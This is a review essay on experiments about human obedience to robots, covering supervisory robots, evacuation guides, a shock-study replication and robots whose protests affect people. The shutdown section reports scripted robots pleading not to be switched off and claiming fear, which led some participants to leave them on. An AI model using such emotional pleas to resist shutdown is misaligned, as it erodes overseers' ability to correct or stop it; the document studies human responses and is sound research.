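SWPS University reports a smaller difference in a 2025 experiment by Konrad Maj and colleagues, who gave the file-renaming task to people supervised by either a human or the robot Pepper. Obedience was 75% under the human and 63% under the robot. That gap is 12 percentage points, compared with 40 in Manitoba, but the experiments differed in country, robot, decade and when the supervisor prodded people. Jim spoke up in Manitoba when someone tried to quit, while in Poland a break of more than ten seconds could be enough to bring a prod, so the supervisor may have caught people before they had decided to leave.

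How well people obeyed differed more than how many obeyed. On average, people renamed 355 files under the human and 224 under Pepper, taking 23 seconds per file with the human and 82 with the robot. These times can't be simple averages over the whole session, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who hardly worked probably raised the average for the robot.

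Participants can disobey a robot without an argument by staying in the chair but barely working. This option is attractive if they dread a confrontation, as Russell and Künstler think Milgram's participants did, and a robot may be bad at judging whether they are trying. The percentage who stay to the end would then overstate the robot's authority.

Participants in the radar experiments did not slack off in this way. They found the targets just as accurately whoever was coaching them, and the cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao than with the human. But they could quit by pressing a button, without arguing with anyone, and they believed they would soon have to pass a test, so slow or careless practice would have hurt only themselves.

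### Power over rewards, height and conversation

In a 2021 experiment with the robot Pepper, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto tested whether giving a robot more power would make it more persuasive. Participants answered questions that tested attention and memory, and Pepper tried to persuade them to change their answers. It acted either as a peer who offered help or as an authority figure who controlled monetary rewards and penalties. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports that Pepper was more persuasive as a peer.

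The robot persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women when it acted as an authority figure, according to Popular Science. Saunderson suggested that the men may have felt threatened and wanted to assert their independence, but he called this speculative.

The finding applies to persuasion, which is different from getting people to follow an order. A supervisor's power to dock someone's pay is no evidence that the supervisor remembers a picture better, but it might get that person to spend another ten minutes renaming files. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot in charge would get less work out of people, though it suggests that giving a robot power can make people resist it.

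Authority did increase influence in an experiment by Hou and colleagues, which *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites. Each participant was in a team with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced the participant more. This comes closer to testing delegated authority than the Manitoba and radar experiments do, because the same kind of robot had more or less influence depending on its position.

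In *A Matter of Height* (2025), students answered more questions for a short robot than for a tall one, although tall people have an advantage over short ones. After each of the 44 students had finished what they thought was the whole experiment, a robotic service table drove up carrying a tablet with a request to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The students could stop after every 25. Those who met a 95-centimeter table answered 132.9 questions on average, and those who met a 132-centimeter table answered 80.6.

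The difference was borderline significant (p = .05), and about as many students picked up the tablet in one group as in the other. Students also reported more discomfort with the tall table. They explained their answers by saying they wanted to help or were curious, which suggests that they were doing a harmless machine a favor. Nobody had put the table in charge, and it did not urge anyone who stopped to continue. A small robot may be good at getting favors without authority.

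Researchers have also tried to make a robot seem authoritative without introducing it as a boss. For *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues asked 11 researchers how they hide the operator in Wizard of Oz experiments. The researchers said they limit what the robot can talk about, keep its response times steady, make it move predictably and don't let it react to things it couldn't see. Chang and colleagues then had a Pepper robot do the opposite, on the theory that a robot would have more authority if it seemed unusually capable or seemed to have a person controlling it.

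In one study, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of the robot Pepper working as a museum guide and had to imagine themselves as the visitor. The robot made four requests, including one to donate 1,000 yen to robot research and one to listen to an advertisement. People who saw the robot behave more freely agreed to 3.53 requests on average, compared with 3.42 for the ordinary version. This difference is very small, and participants only had to watch a 30-second clip, without giving away any real money.

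The same people felt slightly less authority in the room with the more capable robot (3.87 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). Chang and colleagues suspect that the question measured the museum's authority as well as the robot's. In support of this, one participant said the robot could make requests because it represented the museum, and another said it represented a real human. But most said they had the right to decide for themselves, whatever authority the robot had. The robot's livelier conversation may have made people like it more, which would explain why they agreed to more requests even though they saw it as less of an authority.

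### Whose authority is it?

The experiments mostly found that people obey robots less than humans, and obey a robot in the room more than one on a screen. Both results would be expected if robots had weak authority of their own. But a more impressive body should then also increase obedience, and it didn't. Baxter did no better than a modified vacuum cleaner, a computer server did about as well as a Nao, and the shorter service table got more answers than the taller one. If robots do have authority of their own, it doesn't seem to come from size or human-likeness.

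Delegated authority explains these results better, because the vacuum cleaner and the six-foot robot both represented the same laboratory. It also explains why people kept working for a robot they thought was broken. But the human and the robot also represented the same laboratory, and people still obeyed the human more in Manitoba, in the radar experiments and in Poland.

The most likely explanation is that most of the robot's authority comes from the laboratory, and some of it is lost when a robot gives the orders instead of a person. A person in a lab coat who asks for more data is almost certainly saying what the researchers want, but a robot that asks for 5,000 more files might be stuck in a loop, and nobody can tell from its manner whether it is. Refusing a person face to face is also awkward. The evidence favors this explanation, but only indirectly, because none of the experiments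 with the file-renaming or radar tasks varied who the robot was acting for.

To test whether obedience to the robot depends on authority delegated by the laboratory, an experimenter could keep the robot, the task and the prods the same and change only the backing. In one version, the researcher would say that the robot was running the session and giving the laboratory's instructions. In the other, the researcher would say that the robot's remarks were its own and that the laboratory had no view on how long anyone should work. Milgram made a similar comparison in his two versions with a fellow volunteer. If obedience depended on delegation, it should collapse without that backing. If nearly as many people kept renaming files, the robot would have authority of its own.

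Adding a group that got the same prods as text on a screen would show how much the robot itself contributed. Adding a human supervisor, with and without the institution's backing, would show whether people lose as much authority as robots do when that backing is removed. Each group would need about 65 people, many more than in the Manitoba study, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 46% to 23%.

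Leaving out the introduction would not be enough to show whether a robot has authority of its own. In 2018, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot as a guard at the exit of a building without telling people that it had any right to be there, and about 60% followed its directions. But people who find a robot guarding a door are likely to assume that whoever runs the building put it there.

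## 2016 to 2023: robots whose orders could cause harm

Renaming files for a robot takes up a person's afternoon but harms nobody else. In other experiments from 2016 onwards, people who followed a robot's instructions seemed to risk getting hurt, damaging someone else's property or causing another person pain.

### Following a robot out of a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot they had reason to distrust. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the study was about. They followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers,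 steered it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice before taking it to the right one.

While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs.

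All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it, because people in earlier simulations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Another 16 people took part in smaller trials of other faults. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told Georgia Tech that "all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions", but this is true only of the main experiment. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 participants overall followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit, so 11 of the 16 in the smaller trials followed it.

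For the dark room, Robinette and colleagues report only that most people did not leave the way they had come in, which would include anyone who stood and waited beside the robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, a news report on a later experiment, exaggerates this finding when it says that most people decided to follow the robot's suggestion.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. But the hallway people had entered through was full of smoke, which is a good reason to try another exit whoever suggests it. The volunteers presumably wanted to get out, so the robot did not have to overcome any resistance. Following its directions therefore differs from obedience in Milgram's sense.

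Later work in the same line of research shows that people quickly stop following a robot when they have other guidance. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which either one robot led the participant all the way out or a series of robots pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage who followed the robots.

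| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| **One robot leads, no earlier mistake** | 75% | 45% |
| **One robot leads, earlier mistake** | 60% | under 12% |
| **Several robots point, no earlier mistake** | 27% | 2% |
| **Several robots point, earlier mistake** | 19% | 3% |

When nobody else was around, an earlier mistake by the leading robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points. A crowd reduced that share by 30 points even when the robot had made no mistake. Robinette's volunteers had no crowd to copy, and the result might have been very different if other people had been heading for the marked exit.

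People followed a robot more readily in a real building. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed it. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, so the calculation probably excludes a few of them. A real alarm may make people more willing to accept guidance. However, Wagner points out that people who know they are in an experiment are hard to convince of an emergency, and someone who guesses that the fire is fake risks nothing by following the robot.

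### A guard at the exit

In Agrawal and Williams's 2018 experiment, a robot guard stood in front of one exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. It told people that the exit was closed and they should use the other one, a detour of only about 30 meters. The robot, a PR2 with two arms and a torso that can rise, could act as if it meant to stop them, but they had enough room to walk around it and press the button that opened the door. The researchers did not recruit anyone in advance, because people briefed by a researcher may obey for the researcher's sake.

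In a preliminary version, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) used the other exit. In the main version, it had no sign. If someone kept walking towards the exit, it rose and spread its arms, moving them faster if the person approached faster, and 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed. The lower rate for the more threatening robot could be due to chance (p is about .08) or to the missing sign, since a printed notice suggests that whoever runs the building has closed the exit.

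People rated the arm-spreading robot more aggressive than the robot with the sign (2.35 against 1.73 on a five-point scale). Among those who met the arm-spreading robot, people who obeyed rated it slightly less aggressive than people who walked past it (2.28 against 2.44). Agrawal and Williams suggest that people obeyed because they trusted the robot rather than because it intimidated them.

The ratings are poor evidence for this. The difference is very small and far from statistically significant (p = .68). The robot also spread its arms only at people who had ignored its first instruction, so those who turned away immediately may have given lower ratings because they obeyed before seeing it at its most aggressive.

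The safety ratings are even harder to interpret. People who obeyed averaged 2.92 and people who disobeyed averaged 2.33, on a scale where 5 means "extremely unsafe" in the question as printed. Agrawal and Williams take this to mean that the people who obeyed felt safer. If participants used the scale as printed, however, those people felt less safe, and fear becomes a more plausible explanation for their obedience.

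### An android copy of a professor

In *Will People Morally Crack Under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, Aroyo, Kyohei and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would do things they thought were wrong at a robot's request. The robot was an android that looked like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known professor in Japan. Participants were supposed to be assessing how well it could teach. It made 14 requests, each more improper than the last, including one to shred someone's documents. If a participant did not comply, the robot repeated the request more insistently, much as Milgram's experimenter used prods.

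Participants accepted the android's authority and complied even with requests they considered immoral. They seem to have become more reluctant as the requests got worse, but they did not necessarily refuse. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of how people judge the treatment of robots, describes the same pattern in research on robots whose orders push moral boundaries, where people hesitate but ultimately obey.

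Aroyo and colleagues counted agreeing or starting to act as a positive reaction, and silence or refusal as a negative one. Someone who said yes and then stalled could count the same as someone who shredded every page, so it is difficult to say how far participants went.

The fourteen requests came in order of increasing severity, which may also have made people more likely to comply. Some psychologists explain Milgram's results by the small steps between shocks, since a person who has just given 105 volts has little reason to refuse to give 120. Giving other participants one of the worst requests first would have shown how much of the compliance came from the gradual build-up.

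Ishiguro's fame is a more serious problem. Participants who obeyed the android may have been obeying the man it resembled, or assumed that he approved of its requests. He was one of the researchers. This is an unusually literal case of delegated authority, because the robot has its backer's face. His fame could also have made the requests seem less serious, if participants doubted that an eminent professor would let a robot destroy someone's papers. To separate the robot's influence from the professor's, an experimenter would need at least an android copy of someone unknown, and ideally also Ishiguro himself making the same requests.

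### A robot takes over Milgram's experiment

In Poland, Grzyb and colleagues studied the order that would do the most direct harm. Either a professor or a humanoid robot told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a learner in the next room. The researchers screened out anyone likely to know about Milgram's experiments and tested 20 people with each authority.

The session ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland, the two people who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

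*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes the shortened procedure as run by a human. Participants felt a 45-volt sample shock before they started. The learner grunted at the first three shocks and cried out in pain at the later ones, more loudly each time. To spare participants stress, the researchers removed his final demand to be let out. They also told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep the money.

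Konrad Maj, who supervised the robot experiment, said it was, to the team's knowledge, the first to show that people will hurt another person when a robot tells them to. That finding does not depend on the comparison between the robot and the professor. Grzyb and colleagues also conclude that it made no difference which of the two gave the orders, but 20 people per group are too few to support that conclusion.

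### What 18 out of 20 can show

With a sample of only 20 people, the share of people in general who would obey the robot could be higher or lower than 90%. The plausible range covers the true rates that could plausibly produce a result of 18 out of 20.

The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of obedience runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68.3%, a group of 20 would contain 18 or more obedient people only 2.5% of the time. If it were 98.8%, the group would contain 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Rates outside these limits fit the result of 18 out of 20 badly.

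The professor's result was the same, so the interval is too. It is therefore quite possible that 95% of people would obey the professor and 75% would obey the robot, and that the two samples happened to match. By a standard calculation (Newcombe's method), the difference between the groups could be up to 21 percentage points in either direction.

The experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Two people in the professor's group refused, so at least nine of the 20 people in the robot's group would have had to refuse for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If seven had refused, obedience would have fallen to 65%, but the difference would still not have been significant.

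To show that people obey two authorities about equally, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then test enough people to rule out anything larger. If they chose 10 percentage points and the true obedience rate was 90% under both authorities, they would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

Even at the lower end of the interval, 68% of people would give a stranger what they believed were painful shocks because a robot told them to.

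### Why the robot matched the professor

People obeyed robots much less than they obeyed humans in the Canadian file-renaming experiment and the radar experiments, and the 40-point gap in the Canadian experiment is well outside the range consistent with the shock experiment. But the gap was only 12 points in the Polish file-renaming experiment by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), whose team included all three researchers from the shock experiment. A gap of that size could easily have gone undetected in the shock experiment, so the two Polish results are compatible, and only the larger gaps elsewhere need explaining.

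One possible explanation is a ceiling effect. The shortened procedure produced about 90% obedience without a robot, both in an earlier version that the same group ran with a human in charge, described in The Psychologist, and in the examiner condition of the 2025 experiment, where 36 of 40 people went to the end. Obedience to the robot therefore couldn't have been much higher than obedience to the professor. It could have been much lower, but an order that nearly everyone follows may not require much authority.

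The number of prods supports this idea. The median in that examiner condition was zero, so at least half the participants continued without being prodded. In the Canadian file-renaming task, the supervisor used prods when people tried to quit, which is when authority matters most. The shock experiment may have ended before many participants tried to quit.

Counting the experimenter's prods might have revealed a difference that did not show up in the obedience rate, as it did in a 2025 study by Grzyb and Dolinski. Some of their participants taught the learner his syllables before testing him. Of these, 77.5% obeyed, which was not significantly different from the 90% among participants who only tested him, but the experimenter had to prod them significantly more (p = .025).

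Other changes to Milgram's experiment have also made no difference to obedience. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, told some participants that they would later swap places with the learner, and these participants obeyed as much as the others. Petrova (2026), in *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender*, reports a replication in which people obeyed a woman as readily as a man. Either obedience is very robust or the experiments tend to miss modest effects. The shortened procedure can detect some differences, since obedience fell when the learner was in the same room as the participant. Comparing a robot and a professor with the learner in the room would be a harder test of the robot.

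The ceiling effect is closely related to the shorter scale, which stopped at 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's sessions which found that most people who eventually quit had already needed prods. Some of the people who obeyed the robot up to 150 volts might therefore have defied it at higher voltages, and perhaps more of them would have defied the robot than the professor. Nobody has tested this, and ethical limits rule out going past 150 volts with a human actor. An experimenter could put a robot in charge, use all 30 switches, and replace the actor with a computer-generated learner, as Slater and colleagues did in 2006.

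Researchers have tested the effect of a university setting only with human authorities. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, ran the shock procedure inside and outside a university and found no significant difference in obedience. The setting is also a weak explanation for the contrast between tasks, because the file-renaming and radar experiments were university studies too. The setting could still matter more when a robot gives the orders, because the robot may have little authority apart from the institution's. Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's legitimacy affected obedience across Milgram's versions, so the source of an authority's power may be relevant.

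The remaining possible explanation is that continuing was easier, and refusing harder, in the shock experiment. Renaming files takes up the participant's own time, so quitting brings immediate relief. In the shock experiment the harm falls on the learner, and the participant has only ten switches to get through. Refusing may also be more awkward there, because it implies that the person or robot in charge is doing something wrong, while someone who quits a dull task only has to admit to being bored. If this is why the robot did so well, people were more willing to let a robot impose a burden on a stranger than on themselves.

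The evidence on awkwardness comes from Künstler's comparison of Milgram's versions, all of which had human authorities. No one has varied how awkward it is to refuse when a robot is in charge of the shocks. An experimenter could let half the participants stop by quietly pressing a button and make the other half tell the robot directly, then do the same with a professor. If the button made people much more likely to defy the professor but hardly changed how often they defied the robot, that would suggest they obey the robot for some reason other than fear of a confrontation.

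## 2014 to 2025: when the robot to be switched off objects

In Milgram's experiments, the experimenter told the teacher to continue while the learner refused to go on. A robot that pleads not to be switched off puts a participant in a similar position, because the participant can't both follow the order and grant the plea. Refusing either the researcher or the robot may also feel rude.

In a 2007 experiment, the iCat robot pleaded not to be switched off, and every participant switched it off. Every participant heard the plea, so the experiment could not show whether pleading made a difference. Later experiments compared robots that objected with robots that stayed silent.

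### A robot that had built a tower

*How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) reported three experiments in which students at Tufts University commanded a Nao robot to knock down towers of aluminum cans. While the experimenter was out of the room, the robot put the last can on a red tower, raised its arms and said it was very proud of having built the tower itself. The students read in their instructions that knocking down one of the three towers was enough, but that knocking down more cans would test the robot better.

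The robot knocked over the other two towers without complaint. The first time a student told it to knock down the red one, it pointed out that it had just built that tower, and the second time it said it had worked really hard on the tower. The third time it said "Please, no!", knelt down and made sobbing noises. After a fourth command it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over, so it always obeyed a student who kept insisting.

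In the first experiment, all 10 students whose robot never protested had it knock down the red tower, compared with 6 of the 10 whose robot protested. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of .043 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about .087. In the second experiment, every robot protested and 8 of 13 students spared the tower, although the paper's discussion section implies it was 7.

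In their third experiment, Briggs and Scheutz used two robots. One built the tower while the other watched and appeared to celebrate with it. The experimenter then took the builder away, and the student commanded the robot that had watched. It protested on the builder's behalf, and 7 of 14 students spared the tower. With groups this small, a plea for another robot could still be much weaker or stronger than a robot's plea for itself, but it clearly moved some people. In the 2025 experiment, the manager robot instead tells people to act against its partner.

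The Tufts group then tested whether the protest works because the robot looks or sounds human. In Briggs, Gessell and colleagues' *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, the robot that spoke up for the builder was either another Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled machine modified to about the size of a Nao. Four of 13 students spared the tower when the Nao spoke up, and 3 of 14 when the Create did. In Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz's *When Robots Object*, the builder protested either aloud or in text on a laptop screen. Eight of 21 students spared the tower after the spoken protest and 11 of 21 after the written one. *When Robots Object* concludes that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although fewer students spared the tower after the spoken protest.

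Across seven groups, 106 Tufts students faced a protesting robot, and 45 of them (42%) spared the tower. The rate varied from 21% to 62% between groups, no more than chance would produce in groups of this size. The comparison with a robot that didn't protest is weak, because only 10 students in total commanded one.

Students who spared the tower in the test of the robot's looks did not rate the robot as significantly more like a person than the others did, but they agreed less that it was supposed to knock down the red tower. They averaged 3.9 on a nine-point scale, while students who had the tower knocked down averaged 7.7. Some students may have formed this opinion afterwards to justify what they had done. Of the six who explained why they had spared the tower, five mentioned guilt or the robot's distress, and the sixth doubted that the robot would ever obey.

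Nobody had ordered the students to destroy the red tower specifically, so sparing it wasn't disobedience. The Tufts experiments measured whether people would insist on their own command after a robot objected.

### An invitation to switch the robot off

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger study in Germany with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each person spent about ten minutes alone with a Nao, first planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

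The study had a two-by-two design with random assignment. For half of the participants, the robot was sociable. It joked and talked about itself, claiming for instance that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the others, it behaved like a machine, recording each answer and moving on. Half of the participants in each of these conditions later heard the robot object to being switched off.

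At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Participants had seen where the button was but had not been warned about this choice. In the objection groups, the robot then called out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear one. The objection almost certainly caused the difference, because people were assigned at random and the experimenter used the same words for everyone. Whether the robot had been sociable or machine-like made no significant difference to how many people left it on.

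People also needed little prompting to switch off the silent robots. Forty-one of 42 did so after being told only that they could. Participants disagreed about whether this was a request or a free choice. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), their average rating was 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so many had heard something close to an instruction.

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Most of them responded to what the robot had said about itself, whether or not they believed it could be afraid.

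### The longest hesitation came after a machine-like conversation

Horstmann and colleagues also timed the people who did switch the robot off. They had expected people to hesitate longest when the robot had been sociable and then objected. The averages were as follows.

| | Robot objects | Robot stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociable robot** | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| **Machine-like robot** | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

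These times can't be compared directly with those for the iCat, because they run from the end of the robot's objection to the first press of the button. Stopping at the first press was sensible, since about half the people needed several attempts to shut the robot down.

Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with people's impression of the machine-like robot. People who had listened to the sociable robot for ten minutes were used to emotional remarks, but those who had heard only lines like "Your answer has been recorded" suddenly had to make sense of a robot expressing fear. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether people felt such a conflict.

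Two features of the data weaken the finding. The standard deviation in the slowest group was 15.4 seconds, more than the group's average, so a few very slow people may account for much of the gap. The times also exclude everyone who left the robot on. If the sociable robot persuaded the most sympathetic people to leave it on, those who switched it off would have been quicker on average.

Even if the gap is real, it probably doesn't reflect sympathy. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards but did not hesitate longer. The extra delay appeared mainly among people who were keen on technology, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest these people may have been waiting to see what the robot would do next. Among people with negative attitudes towards robots, neither the robot's manner nor its objection made a significant difference to the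 time they took.

### A plea against an earlier instruction

In the German study, people who left the robot on weren't disobeying anyone. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot's plea contradicted a clear instruction. The experimenter told each of 106 students in Hungary to turn on a Nao robot, complete a task with it and turn it off at the end, then stayed in the room behind a partition. When a student was about to turn the robot off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

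Seventy-one students turned the robot off, and the researchers counted the other 35 (33%) as having followed its request. But the 35 include students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that they could turn the robot off without harming it. According to the description of the procedure, participants turned the robot off either way. By Milgram's standard, which counts only a final refusal as disobedience, there may have been no disobedience. The 33% is better evidence of how often a plea makes people stop and check with the person in charge.

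Őrsi and colleagues also varied the student's status relative to the robot. In one version the student and the robot were equals who guided each other across a board of picture tiles. In another the student was the robot's superior and alone decided whether it could make each move. In a third they only talked about a route. The researchers expected equals to give in to the robot more often than superiors, but the rates hardly differed. Thirteen of 38 equals left the robot on, as did 10 of 35 superiors and 12 of 33 students in the third group.

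Being in charge did affect how quickly people decided. Superiors were faster to turn the robot off and slower to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to let a subordinate machine influence them. That may be right, but only ten superiors left the robot on, and the experimenter, who knew which version each student was in, timed the decisions with a stopwatch.

The evidence about attitudes is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Students who turned the robot off did not have significantly more negative attitudes towards robots than those who left it on (p = .39). Negative attitudes predicted turning it off only in a statistical model the researchers chose after trying several combinations of variables. In the same model, people who felt more tension over the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. But the questions about tension included how unsure people had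 been about turning it off, and those who had just stopped to ask the experimenter what to do would naturally say they were unsure.

Beliefs about the mind may also affect whether people switch off a protesting robot. According to Őrsi and colleagues, Spatola's *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (2019) also had a person ask participants to switch off a robot while it protested. Participants who thought of mind and body as separate were more likely to switch it off. Őrsi and colleagues point out that the study reports relationships between variables but not the raw numbers, so readers can't tell how many people refused.

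### Shutting down without a plea

The way a robot shuts down can also affect people. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students in Israel sort screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robotic arm, which leaned in and nodded as if it were interested. A researcher then asked each student to turn the arm off to "prevent overheating." For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm first folded slowly inwards in a movement designed to look like falling asleep.

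Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the ordinary shutdown described it negatively, with words such as "dying" and "lifeless," and one called it tragic and kind of sad. Only 3 of the 20 who saw the designed movement did so, and most of the others said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

People also say that a phone has died, so the word alone doesn't show that the students thought the arm was alive. Their ratings don't suggest it either. Those who saw the ordinary shutdown, in which the arm collapsed, rated it less lifelike than those who saw it fold up, an average of 2.7 against 3.1 on a five-point scale. But many said they found the collapse unpleasant, and 18 of the 20 wanted a different movement, often one like the slow folding they hadn't seen.

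The arm didn't object, and Oberlender and Erel don't mention anyone refusing to turn it off. Refusal was unlikely because the reason they gave for switching the arm off was to protect it. The arm's collapse also came too late to influence the decision. An upsetting shutdown might make someone more reluctant the next time, but each student did this only once.

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) studied a shutdown that people saw but did not cause. Forty-eight people in the United States did a memory task next to an actor posing as another participant. The actor insulted Cozmo, a small toy robot, then shook it and knocked it over. Cozmo either ignored this, made sad and angry movements and noises, or briefly showed sadness and then went blank and unresponsive for 15 seconds.

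People who saw the robot shut down rated the actor's verbal mistreatment as worse, at 6.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5.1 in each of the other groups. They also reported more distress than people who saw the angry and sad reactions. But Tan and colleagues found no clear evidence that those who saw the shutdown did more to help. Nobody in any group told the actor outright to stop, although 27 people discouraged the abuse with remarks such as asking why he was angry. Forty-five of the 48 eventually set the robot upright, some because they felt sorry for it and others because they wanted the experiment to work.

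A robot that complains can also irritate people. Five of the explanations Tan and colleagues collected mentioned that the robot was annoying, all from people who had seen its emotional reactions. At Tufts, students who insisted on knocking down the tower found the protesting robot more annoying than those who spared the tower did. An annoying enough plea may make some people more determined to go ahead.

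### Why everyone complied in 2007 and a third did not later

Three of these experiments are similar enough to compare. In each, a robot pleaded when a person was about to switch it off.

| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Left the robot on |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands, 2007** | A direct order at the moment of switching off | 0 of 38 |
| **Germany, 2018** | An optional invitation at the moment of switching off | 13 of 43 |
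| **Hungary, 2024** | An instruction before the task began | 35 of 106, including undecided people |

The gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. A result of 0 refusals out of 38 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%, well below the 30% in Germany.

The plea can't explain the gap by itself, because the iCat pleaded too. Its plea was weaker, since it asked whether the person was really going to switch it off, while the later robots said they were afraid. But only the Dutch participants had been told that the switch would erase the robot's memory and personality, which should have made them more reluctant.

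Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* attributes the 2007 result to an observing scientist who forced participants to turn the robot off, but that experimenter was in another room. The Hungarian experimenter was closer, just behind a partition, yet a third of the students stopped. Students may have found it easier to ask for advice with someone within earshot. The robots also differed, but at Tufts a wheeled robot and a humanoid one produced similar results.

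The wording of the instruction best explains the difference between the Netherlands and Germany. People given a direct order would have had to disobey it to spare the robot, while people given an invitation could decline. The robot's plea gave them a reason to decline, and hardly anyone did so when the robot was silent. The high rate at Tufts also fits this explanation, because students could spare the red tower and still complete the task.

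The Hungarian result seems to count against this, since those students had an instruction. But they received it before they met the robot, and the plea was the last thing they heard before deciding. Some may reasonably have wondered whether the instruction still applied or whether the plea was part of the test. Once the experimenter told the undecided students that they could safely go ahead, they apparently did. A plea can therefore make people question an order without giving the robot as much authority as the person who gave the order.

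No experiment has varied both the wording of the instruction and whether the robot pleads to stay on. An experimenter could do this with one robot by randomly assigning people to receive a direct order or an optional invitation to switch it off, with or without a plea. Anyone who stopped to ask a question would hear the order or invitation once more, and only people who still left the robot on would count as having spared it. If a direct order reduced the share of people who spared a pleading robot from 30% to 10%, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

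## 2017 to 2025: how groups of robots influence people

When two or more robots are present, a person may respond not only to one robot's plea for itself but also to how the robots treat each other and whether any of them is on the person's side.

Psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an ingroup and other groups outgroups. Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better. For example, a physics student may lend lecture notes to another physicist but not to a historian. When their university plays another at football, the physicist and the historian cheer for the same side because they both belong to a larger group, the university. Wright and colleagues explain that people tend to help ingroup members and give them the benefit of the doubt, but may be neutral rather than hostile toward outsiders. An outsider can become part of the group by working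 with its members.

Entitativity is how much people see a set of individuals as a single unit. A football team in matching shirts has much more of it than strangers at a bus stop. The more a group seems like a unit, the more its members tend to favor one another.

### Robots as teammates

*Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier American experiments with competing teams of humans and robots. In the version that Fraune and colleagues ran in 2017, each team had two humans and two robots, and the researchers measured aggression by the blasts of loud noise that participants gave the other players. Participants favored their own team, and they favored humans over robots. Team membership had the larger effect, so they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other. A later experiment with 102 people varied how many of each participant's teammates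 were human and found the same preference.

This is strong favoritism, since loud noise is unpleasant for a person and presumably not for a robot. But the teams were competing, so participants may have seen blasting an opponent with noise as part of the game.

A robot teammate that behaves badly can lose this advantage. In another experiment, 72 participants judged a disagreeable robot from their own group more harshly than a disagreeable one from outside it. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect.

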